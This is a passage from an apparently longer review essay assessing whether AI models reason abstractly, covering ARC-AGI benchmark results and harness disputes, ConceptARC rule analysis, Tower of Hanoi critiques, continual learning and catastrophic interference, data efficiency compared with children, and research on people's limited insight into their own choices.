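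The survey *The ARC of Progress* found that most single models lost between 40 and 63 per cent of their ARC-AGI-1 score when they moved to ARC-AGI-2, and attributed this to fundamental limits in combining several steps of reasoning. Four months later, Claude Opus 5 loses only about 7 per cent, so the limits were probably not fundamental.

*ARC Prize 2025* argues more convincingly that AI reasoning works well where a model has enough relevant knowledge and a reliable way to check its answers, while people can generalise far beyond what they know. Grid puzzles can meet both conditions, because developers can generate as many practice puzzles as they like and mark them with a program. A high score would then partly reflect crystallised intelligence, although Chollet designed the test to measure fluid intelligence.

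Beger and colleagues gave GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model from late 2025, the public ARC puzzles in the usual digits and then with each digit replaced by a punctuation mark or other symbol. Averaged over two runs, its score fell from 79 to 65 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 and from 23 to 15 per cent on ARC-AGI-2. The researchers suggest that the model had learned peculiarities of the usual format from training on ARC puzzles. It may also just be better at reading rows of digits, which are far more common in ordinary text than rows of punctuation marks. The study is small and preliminary, and it covers only one model. Still, GPT-5.2 kept about four fifths of its score on the first set and two thirds on the second, so familiarity with the digits can't account for most of its success.

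### Right answers from unintended rules

A solver can produce a correct grid without finding the idea the puzzle's designer had in mind. Moskvichev and colleagues built ConceptARC to make this easier to detect. It covers 16 simple concepts, such as inside and outside or above and below, with ten puzzles per concept and three test grids per puzzle, for a total of 480 tasks. In 2023, with three guesses per task, people solved 83 to 97 per cent of the tasks and GPT-4 solved 3 to 33 per cent, depending on the concept.

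Beger and colleagues gave the 480 tasks to o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model got one attempt, with the grids shown as text or images, and with or without being able to write and run Python code. For people, they used first attempts recorded in the earlier study. They then classed each rule by hand as intended if it captured the designers' concept, unintended if it fitted all the examples but relied on something else, and incorrect if it did not fit the examples. Four of them separately classified 192 rules, and any two agreed about 85 per cent of the time on average.

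o3 did best without Python, getting 77.1 per cent of the grids right from text, slightly more than the 73 per cent that people got right from images. The table gives the runs with Python because Beger and colleagues classified all three models' rules only for those runs.

| | Right answers from text | Right answers from images | Share of right answers with an unintended or incorrect rule | Intended rule stated when given images |
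|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 29.2% | 27.2% (text) | 40.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 6.9% | 18.6% (text) | 14.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 5.8% | 27.6% (text) | 23.5% |
| People | not tested | 73% | 7.3% (images) | not known |

More than a quarter of o3's right answers from text came with a rule that was wrong or that the designers did not intend. In one puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle of a row. Claude took the second smallest of the least common numbers, which happened to be right. In another, the solver has to find the shape at the bottom of an overlapping stack. Claude chose the colour that filled the smallest share of the rectangle around it. This often works, because a partly covered shape has gaps, and it would have worked on every test grid in that puzzle. It would fail if the shape on top were a thin cross.

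With images, accuracy instead understates how well the models reason. o3 stated the intended rule for 40.0 per cent of the tasks but solved only 29.2 per cent. Beger and colleagues found visual errors, such as misjudging the size of a grid or putting an object slightly out of place, in about half of o3's image tasks and three quarters of Gemini's. Their figures also imply that o3 stated the intended rule for about 57 per cent of the tasks when it had text. Switching to images thus lowered its accuracy by 46 percentage points, but lowered the share of tasks for which it stated the intended rule by only about 17. Much of the drop in accuracy came from failing to see the puzzle properly, although the output grids alone would suggest that o3 had lost most of its ability to reason.

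The comparison with people is less certain. The experimenters had asked people for their rules only after a correct answer, and about 19 per cent of those rules were missing or too unclear to classify. If all of these were unintended or incorrect, the human figure would be 26 per cent rather than 7, nearly the same as o3's. That is very unlikely, because intended rules outnumbered the others by about ten to one among those Beger and colleagues could classify. But the true gap could be much smaller than the table shows.

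People did not see the puzzles as rows of digits. If they had, they might also have noticed patterns in the numbers. Beger and colleagues acknowledge this and reply that they are criticizing the habit of treating high scores on the text version as proof of humanlike abstraction. That reply is fair, but it doesn't show how people would do under the models' conditions. Beger and colleagues also found that people's rules used words like "shape" and "line" more often, while models' rules used words like "cell" and "row", as one would expect if people were describing a picture and models a table of numbers.

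A model's stated rule may not be the one it actually used, though in over 90 per cent of the cases that Beger and colleagues checked, the model's grid was consistent with the rule. The models were also inconsistent between attempts. On 48 tasks that each model attempted three times, its rule received the same classification every time in only a little over half the cases. Over all its attempts with text, o3 produced the intended rule at least once for 412 of the 480 tasks, so it often had these concepts available but used a different rule that also fitted the task.

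All three models date from 2025, and Beger and colleagues tested none of them at the highest effort. Their results do not show how Claude Opus 5 solves its puzzles.

### Failed abstraction or a different one

An unintended rule identifies something the examples share, so whether it counts as an abstraction depends on how far it generalizes to new cases. Gemini's rule for the top-and-bottom puzzle failed on the next grid. Claude's rule for the overlapping shapes would have worked for slightly more cases.

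Other unintended rules are closer to real abstractions. In a puzzle about inside and outside, Gemini wrote that a magenta cell should turn black if it touches a black area that connects to the edge of the grid. Beger and colleagues treat this as a substitute for the concept of containment, but being able to reach the edge without crossing a wall is a good account of what "outside" means, and a mathematician might prefer it. The rule's weakness is that it applies to one cell at a time. If a large magenta square lay outside, the rule would presumably turn its outer cells black and leave the middle magenta.

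A handful of examples always fits more than one rule. People given the top-and-bottom puzzle think in terms of objects and their positions because they see the world that way, and the designers, being human too, count a rule of that kind as correct. A model that receives the puzzle as rows of digits has less reason to prefer such a rule, since nothing in the digits indicates that their numerical order is meaningless.

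ConceptARC therefore tests both whether a solver can abstract and whether it tends to choose the same abstractions as people. The second matters in practice because someone who shows an assistant two examples of how to tidy a spreadsheet wants it to pick up the rule she had in mind, not another rule that also fits. But a system could be good at abstraction and still choose different rules than people would, and Beger and colleagues say that such choices can be useful, for instance in finding new patterns in scientific data.

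Testers can tell rival rules apart by adding cases on which they disagree. If testers renumber the colours, the puzzle stays the same, but any rule that depends on the numbers will give a different answer. A rule that still works after this kind of change, and after changes of size, shape and position, should count as an abstraction whether or not a person would have thought of it.

### Shuffled alphabets and familiar subjects

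Researchers had already had a similar argument over letter-string puzzles, in which abcd changes to abce and the solver has to change ijkl in the same way. In 2023 Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, matched people on these puzzles. Damian Hodel and Jevin West replied in *Response* (2023) that a general ability should not depend on the alphabet. They tested altered alphabets and steps of two letters, so that abcd becomes abcf. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), Lewis and Mitchell used both shuffled alphabets and alphabets of symbols, and checked separately whether the models understood the basics of the altered task. In both studies the models did worse on variations that people handled well.

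*Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024) responds to the critics by arguing that the altered puzzles also test counting. To find the letter two places after t in an unfamiliar alphabet, the solver has to locate t and count forward, and language models of the time were bad at counting. GPT-4 did roughly as well as people when it could run code to count, and much worse when it couldn't.

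This is a good reply. A person can move a finger along the printed alphabet, so letting the model count by computer removes the kind of handicap Firestone describes. The reply supports the view that GPT-4 had the concept of "the next letter in the order" but had trouble applying it. Because it concerns GPT-4, though, it does not answer the criticism of the original claim about GPT-3. Both models are now old, and their scores are of historical interest. More recently, GPT-5.2 did worse when symbols replaced the digits in ARC puzzles, which suggests that newer models can still be sensitive to unfamiliar symbols.

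People are sensitive to the surface of a problem too, as their trouble with Wason's cards shows. In *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* (2024), Andrew Lampinen, Ishita Dasgupta and colleagues compared people and language models on Wason's task, on whether one statement follows from another, and on judging whether arguments are valid. An argument can be valid even if its claims are absurd, as in "All birds are fish and all fish can drive, so all birds can drive." Both people and models generally reasoned more accurately when their knowledge of the world favoured the logically correct answer than when it favoured the wrong one.

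Given this result, anyone who concludes that a model doesn't reason merely because the subject matter affects its answers would have to conclude the same about people. The causes may still differ, however. A model might make these mistakes because it learned from text by people who made them. The study tested models from before developers routinely trained them to work through problems step by step, and such training could reduce the effect.

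### The Tower of Hanoi

In 2025 a different criticism, about how models perform as puzzles get longer, attracted a lot of attention. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple, compared ordinary language models with reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. One of its puzzles was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With *N* disks this takes at least 2ᴺ − 1 moves, so three disks need at least 7 moves, eight need 255 and fifteen need 32,767.

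On small puzzles, the ordinary models did at least as well as the reasoning models. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, and both kinds scored zero on large ones. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which re-examined two of the puzzles, notes that performance on the Tower of Hanoi fell sharply beyond about eight disks. The models also wrote less when a puzzle was too hard for them.

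*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) objects that the original study's Tower of Hanoi test required models to write out every move. In preliminary tests, several models achieved very high accuracy when asked instead for a short program that would print the solution for fifteen disks. The comment also argues that the number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty, because the Tower of Hanoi takes many moves but each one is easy to find. Some of the original study's River Crossing puzzles had no solution, so a score of zero on those puzzles is not evidence of poor reasoning.

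Writing a program that solves the Tower of Hanoi is weak evidence of reasoning, because the puzzle is a standard programming exercise and a model will have seen the solution many times. Failing to list thousands of moves is also weak evidence that a model cannot reason, because even a small error rate makes a mistake likely over that many moves. Suppose a model makes each move correctly with probability 0.999, independently of the others. It would complete the puzzle about 77 per cent of the time with eight disks, 36 per cent with ten and under 2 per cent with twelve. On a graph this would look like a sudden collapse, although the model would be no worse at any single move. Most people would also make a mistake somewhere in the 4,095 moves that twelve disks require.

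A constant rate of slips doesn't explain everything, since it would not make a model write less on harder puzzles. But understanding how the Tower of Hanoi works is a different ability from carrying out the solution without an error. To move the whole stack, you move everything above the largest disk out of the way, move the largest disk, then put the rest back on top, and the same method works for each smaller stack. The abstract part is grasping this method, and the length of the list of moves a model can write is a poor measure of whether it has done so.

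### Unpublished and open problems in mathematics

A model may have practised or memorised puzzles with familiar formats and well-known solutions, but this is less of a concern with research mathematics. FrontierMath, a benchmark from the research organisation Epoch AI, consists of unpublished problems whose answers a program can check. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98 per cent on the benchmark's fourth and hardest tier.

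Although FrontierMath's problems are unpublished, OpenAI funded the benchmark and has had access to many of them. The benchmark also grades only the final answer, so a model can sometimes get the right number by working out small cases and guessing how the pattern continues, without being able to prove it.

Unsolved problems avoid the first difficulty, because there is no solution to remember. OpenAI says in *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* that GPT-5.6 Sol solved one of these, the cycle double cover conjecture from the 1970s. According to the conjecture, if every town in a road network stays reachable when any single road is closed, then there is a set of round trips that together use each road exactly twice. In a network shaped like the edges of a cube, the round trips can follow the six faces, since each edge lies on two faces. The hard part is proving that such a set exists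 for every network that meets the condition.

If the proof is correct, the model cannot have copied it from an existing one or strung it together from plausible mathematical phrases, because a long argument assembled that way would almost certainly contain a mistake. Since there are infinitely many such networks, a proof has to rest on a property they all share. A system that finds that property has reasoned abstractly by any test based on what it can do. The unqualified version of the second premise, that AI systems cannot reason abstractly, would then be false of at least one system in at least one field.

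Critics attribute the Erdős proofs to a fast search through known techniques, and the same may be true here. But much of what mathematicians do also fits that description, and there are so many possible combinations that a search needs good judgement about which ones to try. A more serious limitation is that mathematics suits AI systems unusually well. Much of it is written down, and a proof is either valid or not, so developers can reward a model for correct work. *ARC Prize 2025* expects AI reasoning to be reliable under these conditions. A proof about networks is therefore poor evidence of how a model would judge a legal dispute or the layout of an unfamiliar kitchen.

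A company's announcement about its own model is not independent confirmation. Specialists can take months to check a proof of a famous conjecture, though checking goes faster if someone writes the proof in a form that a computer can verify line by line. How much a result shows about the model also depends on who chose the problem, how much mathematicians guided the work and whether the central idea was already in the literature. A reader cannot tell from one success how many other problems the model tried and failed to solve.

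## How well current systems adapt to the unfamiliar

A system that proves theorems could still be very bad at working out what an unfamiliar task requires. A mathematician trying to prove a conjecture knows what would count as success, but someone on her first day in an unfamiliar office may have to find out by trying things and seeing what happens.

### Context, notes and weights

People adapt in several ways at once. On her first morning, a new employee keeps in mind that the printer jams when the tray is full, and she writes the door code on a card. After a year, she can hear in a customer's voice that a complaint is about to get worse. She developed that skill through repeated experience that changed her brain, and could not have gotten it from a written note.

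A deployed language model can keep new information in its context until the conversation ends, and can save it in notes for later use. *Continual Harness* (Karten) describes a harness that lets a model store memories, write reusable skills and revise its own instructions as it works. Starting without memories or hand-made tools, the system reached early and middle milestones in two Pokémon games.

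But a year of customer complaints does not change the model's weights. The developer may train a later version on records of such conversations. Until then, the model is no better at understanding customers than it was at release.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, the successor to the grid puzzles, tests adaptation within a single game. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation's technical report, describes a collection of small video games played on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing changes between moves, so reaction speed doesn't matter. The only instructions a model receives are that it is playing a game and that its goal is to win.

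In one game, for example, the player has to reproduce a pattern shown in the corner by turning a bucket with one key and dipping it in paint with another. This game requires all four abilities the benchmark tests. The player must explore by pressing keys, build a model of what the keys do, realise that the pattern is the goal, and plan a series of turns and dips to produce it.

The designers tried to make the games depend on very little prior knowledge. Players need to understand objects, simple geometry, basic physics and the idea that some things pursue goals. The games contain no letters or numbers, and they never use green to mean "go". To check that two games were different enough, the designers tested whether a single program could solve both and be at most half the combined length of two separate solutions. If it could, the games were probably too similar.

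Anyone can play 25 of the 135 games, and ARC Prize keeps the other 110 unpublished. The unpublished games are harder and deliberately unlike the public ones, so a score on the public set is much weaker evidence of adaptation. The main results come from 55 of the unpublished games, which ARC Prize uses to test commercial models.

### What the score measures

ARC Prize scores each level by comparing the number of actions a model took, *a*, with a human baseline, *h*:

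level score = [ min(1.15, *h* / *a*) ]².

If the baseline is 10 actions, a model that takes 20 scores (10/20)², or 25 per cent. ARC Prize stops a run at about five times the human count, so a model that only just finishes within that limit scores about 4 per cent for the level. Squaring the ratio makes the score fall quickly when a player succeeds by trying everything.

Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first contributes 1/15 of the score and the last 5/15. A model that plays the first three levels as efficiently as the baseline and then gets stuck scores 6/15, or 40 per cent. A model that finishes all five using nearly 1.6 times as many actions as the baseline scores about the same. Readers therefore can't tell from the total score whether a model failed to understand some games or understood them all slowly.

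The human baseline is also more demanding than it sounds. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the baseline for a level is roughly the middle result among those who completed it, so people who gave up don't lower it. ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100 per cent of the games, meaning that at least two people finished each one, though six or more finished many of them. OpenAI estimated from the records of the public games that the average human tester would score 48 per cent.

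The score counts only actions taken in the game, so it is a good measure of how much a player needs to try in order to learn the game. A model can deliberate for as long as it likes before each move, and the score includes neither that computing nor the model's earlier training.

### From under 1 per cent to nearly 100

| Model | Month in 2026 | Score on unpublished games | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
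| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | ARC Prize's ordinary harness |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | ARC Prize's ordinary harness |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | ARC Prize's ordinary harness |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | ARC Prize's ordinary harness |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 99.9% | One that preserves the model's reasoning |

By mid-November, ARC Prize listed scores of 100 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2, 99.1 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.7 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. How much they improve on Astra depends on which of Astra's two scores is the right comparison.

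Many other models still scored near the bottom on ARC-AGI-3. Inkling 2 Small, which Thinking Machines released in November, solved 81.7 per cent of ARC-AGI-2 but scored 2.6 per cent on ARC-AGI-3. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 78.1 per cent on the first test and 5.8 per cent on the second. Models that can infer a rule from finished examples evidently can't always discover one by acting. Another possible explanation for the gap is that developers had more time to generate practice material for the older test.

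Practice may have helped the leading models too. The *ARC-AGI-3* report suggests this happened with the earlier puzzles. It cites a Google model that called the digit 3 green and the digit 6 magenta, as the ARC puzzles do, although nobody had told it the colours. A company could also train a model on thousands of invented games. This would help less with ARC-AGI-3, since the private games differ from the public ones, but ARC Prize can't inspect everything in a company's training data.

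### What the early models got wrong

In May 2026, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 recordings of the two models playing public games, and their written reasoning. Both models scored under 0.5% on the unpublished games. The analysts wrote a strategy for each game, had AI coding assistants compare the models' reasoning with it, and checked the findings by hand.

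Most often, the models identified what an action did but not how it fitted into the game. In the paint game, Opus 4.7 had identified by its fourth move that one key turned the bucket, and by its sixth it had seen the other key dip the bucket in paint. It never worked out that it should turn the bucket and then dip it to copy the pattern, and it scored zero.

The models also mistook unfamiliar games for familiar ones. GPT-5.5 treated a game about combinations of keys as Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy bricks. Mitchell puts analogy at the centre of human thought, but here it led the model to infer a whole set of rules from a superficial resemblance and waste moves testing them.

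Finishing a level could still leave a model with a false belief about how the game worked. In another game, Opus finished the first level in 37 moves while wrongly believing that a click teleported its character. That level could be completed despite the mistake, but the next one required matching shapes and pushing them into place, and Opus kept clicking on the targets instead.

ARC Prize found that Opus tended to commit to a wrong theory, while GPT-5.5 often mentioned the right idea among several others but never settled on it. In a game built around mirror images, GPT-5.5 named the mirror effect and then went on comparing the game with Tetris, Frogger and Pong. Poor reasoning could explain this behavior, but so could the model losing its earlier reasoning after every move, and OpenAI later argued that something very similar was happening to its models.

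The difference by September was large. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking the game and planning moves. The earlier models had failed to build such rules, which are abstractions in the ordinary sense because they cover positions the player has not reached yet.

Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 per cent of levels. That would give it a score above 90 per cent, so the figure evidently comes from runs that preserved its reasoning. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, Astra took an average of 51.7 per cent fewer actions per level than human solvers.

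Some of the earlier models' trouble may have come from reading grids rather than from discovering rules. *DiG-bench* (2026) replaced the pictures in five public ARC-AGI-3 games with short strings of text. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had scored 0.4 per cent on the unpublished ARC-AGI-3 games in March, cleared every level of all five text versions, and people no longer had an advantage in efficiency. The text versions could not reproduce the spatial part of some puzzles, and the public games were already easier than the unpublished ones, so the result does not show that Gemini could have played the original games if it had seen them properly. But it does suggest that models of early 2026 could discover the rules of a game by playing it.

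### Memory between moves

The dispute over Astra's two scores began with an earlier OpenAI model. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that ARC Prize's harness deleted GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after each action. The model could still see its past moves and the brief notes it had attached to them. When the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part.

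OpenAI changed two settings so that the model kept its reasoning and summarised a long history instead of losing the beginning. With these changes, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3 per cent on the public games, up from 13.3 per cent, and produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI said it already used these settings in its own products. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared this score with Claude Opus 5's 30.2 per cent, but the comparison is unfair to Opus, whose score comes from the harder unpublished games.

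ARC Prize had good reason to use a plain harness, because a person can build her own understanding of a game into the software, and the score then partly measures that understanding. In early tests for the March report, a harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from zero to 97.1 per cent on one game and left it at zero on another. ARC Prize also built a harness that replays human solutions, to show that a high score on public games can mean little. The same problem affects the claim by the software project Strands Agents that its harness raised Opus 5's score to 99.95 per cent, apparently on the public games.

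The opposing argument is that people keep their thoughts between moves. A chess player who had to forget her plan each time she touched a piece, and work it out again from the list of moves, would play worse, and nobody would count her memory as outside help. OpenAI trains its models to work with access to their earlier reasoning. By the standard that Firestone applies to infants and chimpanzees, removing that reasoning handicaps the models, and testers should restore it before concluding that an ability is missing.

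In *The Extended Mind* (1998), the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers discussed a similar case. They imagined Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he needs to know in a notebook, which he uses to get to a museum. They argued that the notebook does for Otto what biological memory does for others, so its contents are among his beliefs. Someone who rejects this can still accept that Otto found his own way to the museum. If a friend had drawn the route in the notebook beforehand, Otto would deserve less credit, though the notebook would be just as much a part of him.

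Who wrote a system's notes matters more than where the system stores them. Agno, which makes software for AI agents, says that notes written by GPT-5.6 raised a smaller Google model's score from 37 to 96 per cent. The notes seem to have described the same games that the smaller model played. If so, it was following directions rather than adapting. A harness that only feeds a model's own thoughts back to it gives it no such directions.

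François Chollet took much the same position when he replied to OpenAI. He ruled out harnesses that were made for the benchmark or contained knowledge of its format, but accepted general settings available to every customer. He acknowledged that using different settings for different companies could make comparisons less equal, but found this acceptable if testers report the settings and the cost. ARC Prize therefore published Astra's results both ways in September.

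On this reasoning, 99.9 per cent is a fair measure of the system that OpenAI sells, and 62.7 per cent is better for comparing models under equal conditions. Memory can't account for the whole improvement since the spring. In May, ARC Prize gave a general-purpose harness memory and the ability to run code, and it scored only 5.2 per cent on the public games. Astra scored far higher on harder games without the special treatment.

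Preserving a model's reasoning between moves seems to reduce its need to think harder. On the ordinary harness, where Astra had to reconstruct its understanding before every move, its score rose from 38.6 per cent at medium effort to 62.7 per cent at maximum effort. When the harness preserved its reasoning, Astra scored 98.4 per cent at medium effort.

Live Science reports complaints that the special harness is proprietary and that Astra's published score changed from 98.6 to 99.9 per cent around its release. ARC Prize's results include both scores, the first at maximum effort and the second at high effort, so the change looks like a switch to the best of several settings. This is slightly flattering but makes no practical difference. The complaint about secrecy is stronger, because the harness passes along reasoning that outsiders can't read, and they have to trust the company that it contains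 only the model's own work.

### What ARC Prize concludes

ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Its president, Greg Kamradt, called Astra the best model the foundation had tested and "meaningful progress towards generalization", but wrote that the foundation was not claiming it is AGI. When the foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that a perfect score would not prove a system is AGI. The benchmark's games are closed worlds in which the same action always has the same effect, unlike an office, where equipment can fail unpredictably and colleagues change their minds.

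OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went further and suggested that people may one day look back on Astra as the moment AGI arrived. Other tests give some reason for caution. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench, which tests whether a system can complete multi-step business tasks across several applications. These tasks are closer to a first day at work than puzzle games are. Efficient learning in small, consistent worlds is a real achievement, and a model that lacked it in the spring had it by the autumn. Separate tests are needed to show how much of this ability carries over to settings where the goal is vague and feedback takes weeks.

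### Learning that lasts

ARC-AGI-3 does not test whether a player can remember a game a week later. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, gives that ability much more weight. It measures AI systems against a well-educated adult, whose abilities it divides into ten equally weighted areas drawn from psychologists' research on intelligence. GPT-4 scored 27 per cent overall and GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model in August 2025, scored 57 per cent, but both scored zero on storing new long-term memories.

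Hendrycks and colleagues think very long contexts work around this gap without closing it. They also warn against relying on the total score. A system could score 90 per cent with no long-term memory, but it would be like a capable colleague with amnesia who needs a briefing every morning.

After a surgeon removed parts of his brain in 1953 to treat his epilepsy, Henry Molaison forgot new events within minutes. He could still hold a conversation and scored above average on an intelligence test. Few people would say that he had lost his general intelligence, so it can't depend on forming lasting memories of events. But Molaison had already spent 27 years learning as other people do, and he could still learn some new skills. He got better from day to day at tracing a star while watching his hand in a mirror, although each time he thought he had never done it before. A language model without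 notes doesn't retain new skills or memories of events from one conversation to the next.

### Whether imitators can learn on the job

Some critics think this weakness follows from how language models learn. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, argued in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that a language model learns to say what a person would say and does not learn from the results of its own actions. An animal tries something, sees whether it worked and adjusts. Sutton thinks a system that doesn't learn this way has no basis for learning on the job.

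Patel makes a more practical version of the argument. Patel thinks trying to improve a language model by rewriting its instructions is roughly like teaching the saxophone by letting a student try once, sending her away at the first mistake and writing careful notes for the next student, who has never played either. No student will play well just from reading the notes, however good they become.

Imitation can produce a system that learns, at least within a task. In 2022 Michael Laskin and colleagues at DeepMind recorded the complete histories of programs learning by trial and error, from their first clumsy attempts to skilled play. They trained a Transformer to predict the next action in these histories. When they gave it new tasks of the same kind, it got better with practice although its weights stayed fixed. A network trained only on expert play may learn only expert moves, but these histories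 showed programs improving, so predicting the next action well meant improving too.

Models' later training also goes beyond imitation, and Astra learned from the consequences of its actions in ARC-AGI-3. Sutton's objection now applies mainly to what happens after the game ends.

Patel's objection is harder to answer. Whatever a deployed model learns has to fit into its context or its notes. That works well enough for facts and for any skill that a program can express. If a model writes code that sorts invoices correctly, its successor doesn't have to practise sorting them. But nobody can write down how to recognise a friend's walk, and people probably learn a good deal of that kind of knowledge from a year in an office.

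### Why the weights stay frozen

Continuing to train a model while it is in use could help it adapt to unfamiliar tasks. But the new training can damage earlier abilities, because the same weights store everything the model has learned.

A network with two weights can show how learning a new task can disrupt an old one. Suppose the network multiplies two inputs by the weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ and adds the results. With both weights at 1, it correctly outputs 2 for the inputs (1, 1). It is then trained to output 3 for (1, 0). Because the second input is zero, only *w*₁ affects the output, and training raises it to 3. The network now gets the new task right but outputs 4 for (1, 1). Weights of 3 and −1 would work for both tasks, and alternating between the tasks during training would have found them, but training on the new task alone leaves *w*₂ at 1.

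Neural networks can lose old skills when they learn new ones, a problem Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described in 1989 and called catastrophic interference. Their network learned to add one to other numbers, then learned to add two and quickly lost the ability to add one. The effect also occurs in language models. Jessy Lin and colleagues taught one a set of new facts in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025), and its score on an older set of questions fell by 89 per cent. When they changed only the few weights most specific to the new facts, the model learned just as much, but its score fell by only 11 per cent.

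Networks can also lose some of their ability to learn new tasks. Shibhansh Dohare, Sutton and colleagues trained one on a long series of tasks, each requiring it to tell two kinds of picture apart. It got 89 per cent right on an early task but only 77 per cent on the 2,000th, about as well as a shallow network. Periodically resetting a few little-used parts of the network largely prevented the decline.

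*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026) describes a way to turn what a model learns in its context into lasting knowledge. Idan Shenfeld and colleagues showed a model an example of a new skill, then used its improved answers to train the same model without the example. Because the answers come from the model itself, they stay close to what it already does, and training on them changes less of its existing behavior. The model learned several skills one after another without getting worse at the earlier ones. This is good evidence that forgetting is not inevitable, though learning a few skills in a laboratory is much less demanding than years of varied work.

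Another reason developers keep the weights fixed is that they test a model for dangerous behaviour before release, and a model that kept changing would soon differ from the one they tested. Some of the gap between people and deployed models is therefore due to developers' choices, though nobody has yet shown that a large model could learn safely for years.

### How much data people and models need

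Children learn language from far fewer words than models do. Alex Warstadt and colleagues, who run the BabyLM competition for training models on child-sized amounts of language, estimate that a child encounters fewer than 100 million words by age 13. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on more than 15 trillion tokens in 2024, or roughly 11 trillion words. At that rate, a child would need almost a million and a half years to encounter as many words.

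The ratio of about 100,000 to one exaggerates the difference in some respects. In the first BabyLM competition, the best network trained on 100 million words outscored models trained on trillions of words on the organisers' tests of grammar and basic language understanding. Much of a commercial model's training data evidently goes into knowledge that no child has, such as contract law, organic chemistry and dozens of languages.

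Children also learn from more than words. Yann LeCun has estimated that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and that the eyes send the brain about two megabytes a second, or roughly 10¹⁴ bytes in total. Fifteen trillion tokens contain several times less data. But most of what the eyes send is repetitive, and children who are blind from birth still learn to speak fluently, so the quantity of visual data can't be what makes language learning quick.

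A more common reply is that babies inherit much of their ability from evolution. On this view, a model's pretraining should be compared to hundreds of millions of years of animal evolution. Experiments on babies' core knowledge support the idea that they start with some knowledge.

Evolution could have passed on only a limited amount of information. The human genome has about three billion base pairs, each of which can be one of four kinds and so carries two bits. That is 750 megabytes for the entire body. A model with a trillion 16-bit weights takes up two terabytes, more than 2,500 times as much. The genome is too small to specify the contents of an educated mind, so it must supply something more compact, such as a plan for wiring the brain, some basic expectations and a good way of learning. These can still greatly reduce how much experience a person needs. For example, an infant who expects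 hidden objects to go on existing doesn't need to learn this separately for every toy.

The reply from evolution is therefore partly right, but it does not make people and models equivalent. People also learn quickly in areas for which evolution can't have prepared them directly, such as algebra or driving. If pretraining corresponds to evolution, the fair test is how much data people and models each need to learn something new afterwards. Models sometimes do very well on this test. In 2024 Google gave Gemini 1.5 Pro a grammar book, a word list and about 400 translated sentences in Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers. Google reported that the model translated from English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had learned from the same material. Seth Aycock and colleagues later found that models given the book learned almost entirely from its example sentences and hardly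 at all from its explanations of grammar. A few hundred sentences are still very little data, but the model, unlike the person, retained no Kalamang after the session ended.

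## How far the human mind is understood

The person who learned Kalamang from the same material as Gemini almost certainly could not have explained how they did it in enough detail for anyone to build a system that learns the same way. Scientists who study people could explain it only somewhat better. In terms of Marr's levels of analysis, they know a lot about the problems people solve and about neurons, but much less about the procedures the brain uses to solve those problems.

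Psychologists can predict that most people will fail the abstract version of Wason's card task and pass the version about a drinking-age rule. Biologists can describe the electrical pulse of a nerve cell with equations that Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published in 1952. Neither kind of knowledge explains how a person gets from reading the rule in Wason's task to picking a card.

For some simpler tasks, researchers have worked out much of the procedure people use. In 1972 Guy Groen and John Parkman timed first-graders doing small sums and found that the time depended mainly on the smaller number. A child adding 3 and 5 seemed to start at 5 and count up three. In 1987 Robert Siegler used children's own reports to show that averaging the times had hidden a mixture of procedures. Asked after each sum how they had done it, the children reported counting up from the larger number only 36 per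 cent of the time. Otherwise they said they had remembered the answer, guessed or counted in another way. Their times fitted Groen and Parkman's theory well on the sums where they reported counting up from the larger number, and poorly on the others.

### Asking people why they chose

Adults are often bad at explaining their own choices. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes an experiment in which 52 shoppers judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, yet nobody mentioned position as a reason. When the interviewer asked whether position had affected their choice, nearly all of them denied it.

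People also said they were influenced by things that had no effect. In another experiment, 152 students read a passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally drowns her baby. Some read a version that left out a description of the baby's messy crib, which made no detectable difference to the emotional impact they reported. But 86 per cent of the students who had read the description said it had increased the impact, and students who had not read it predicted nearly the same thing.

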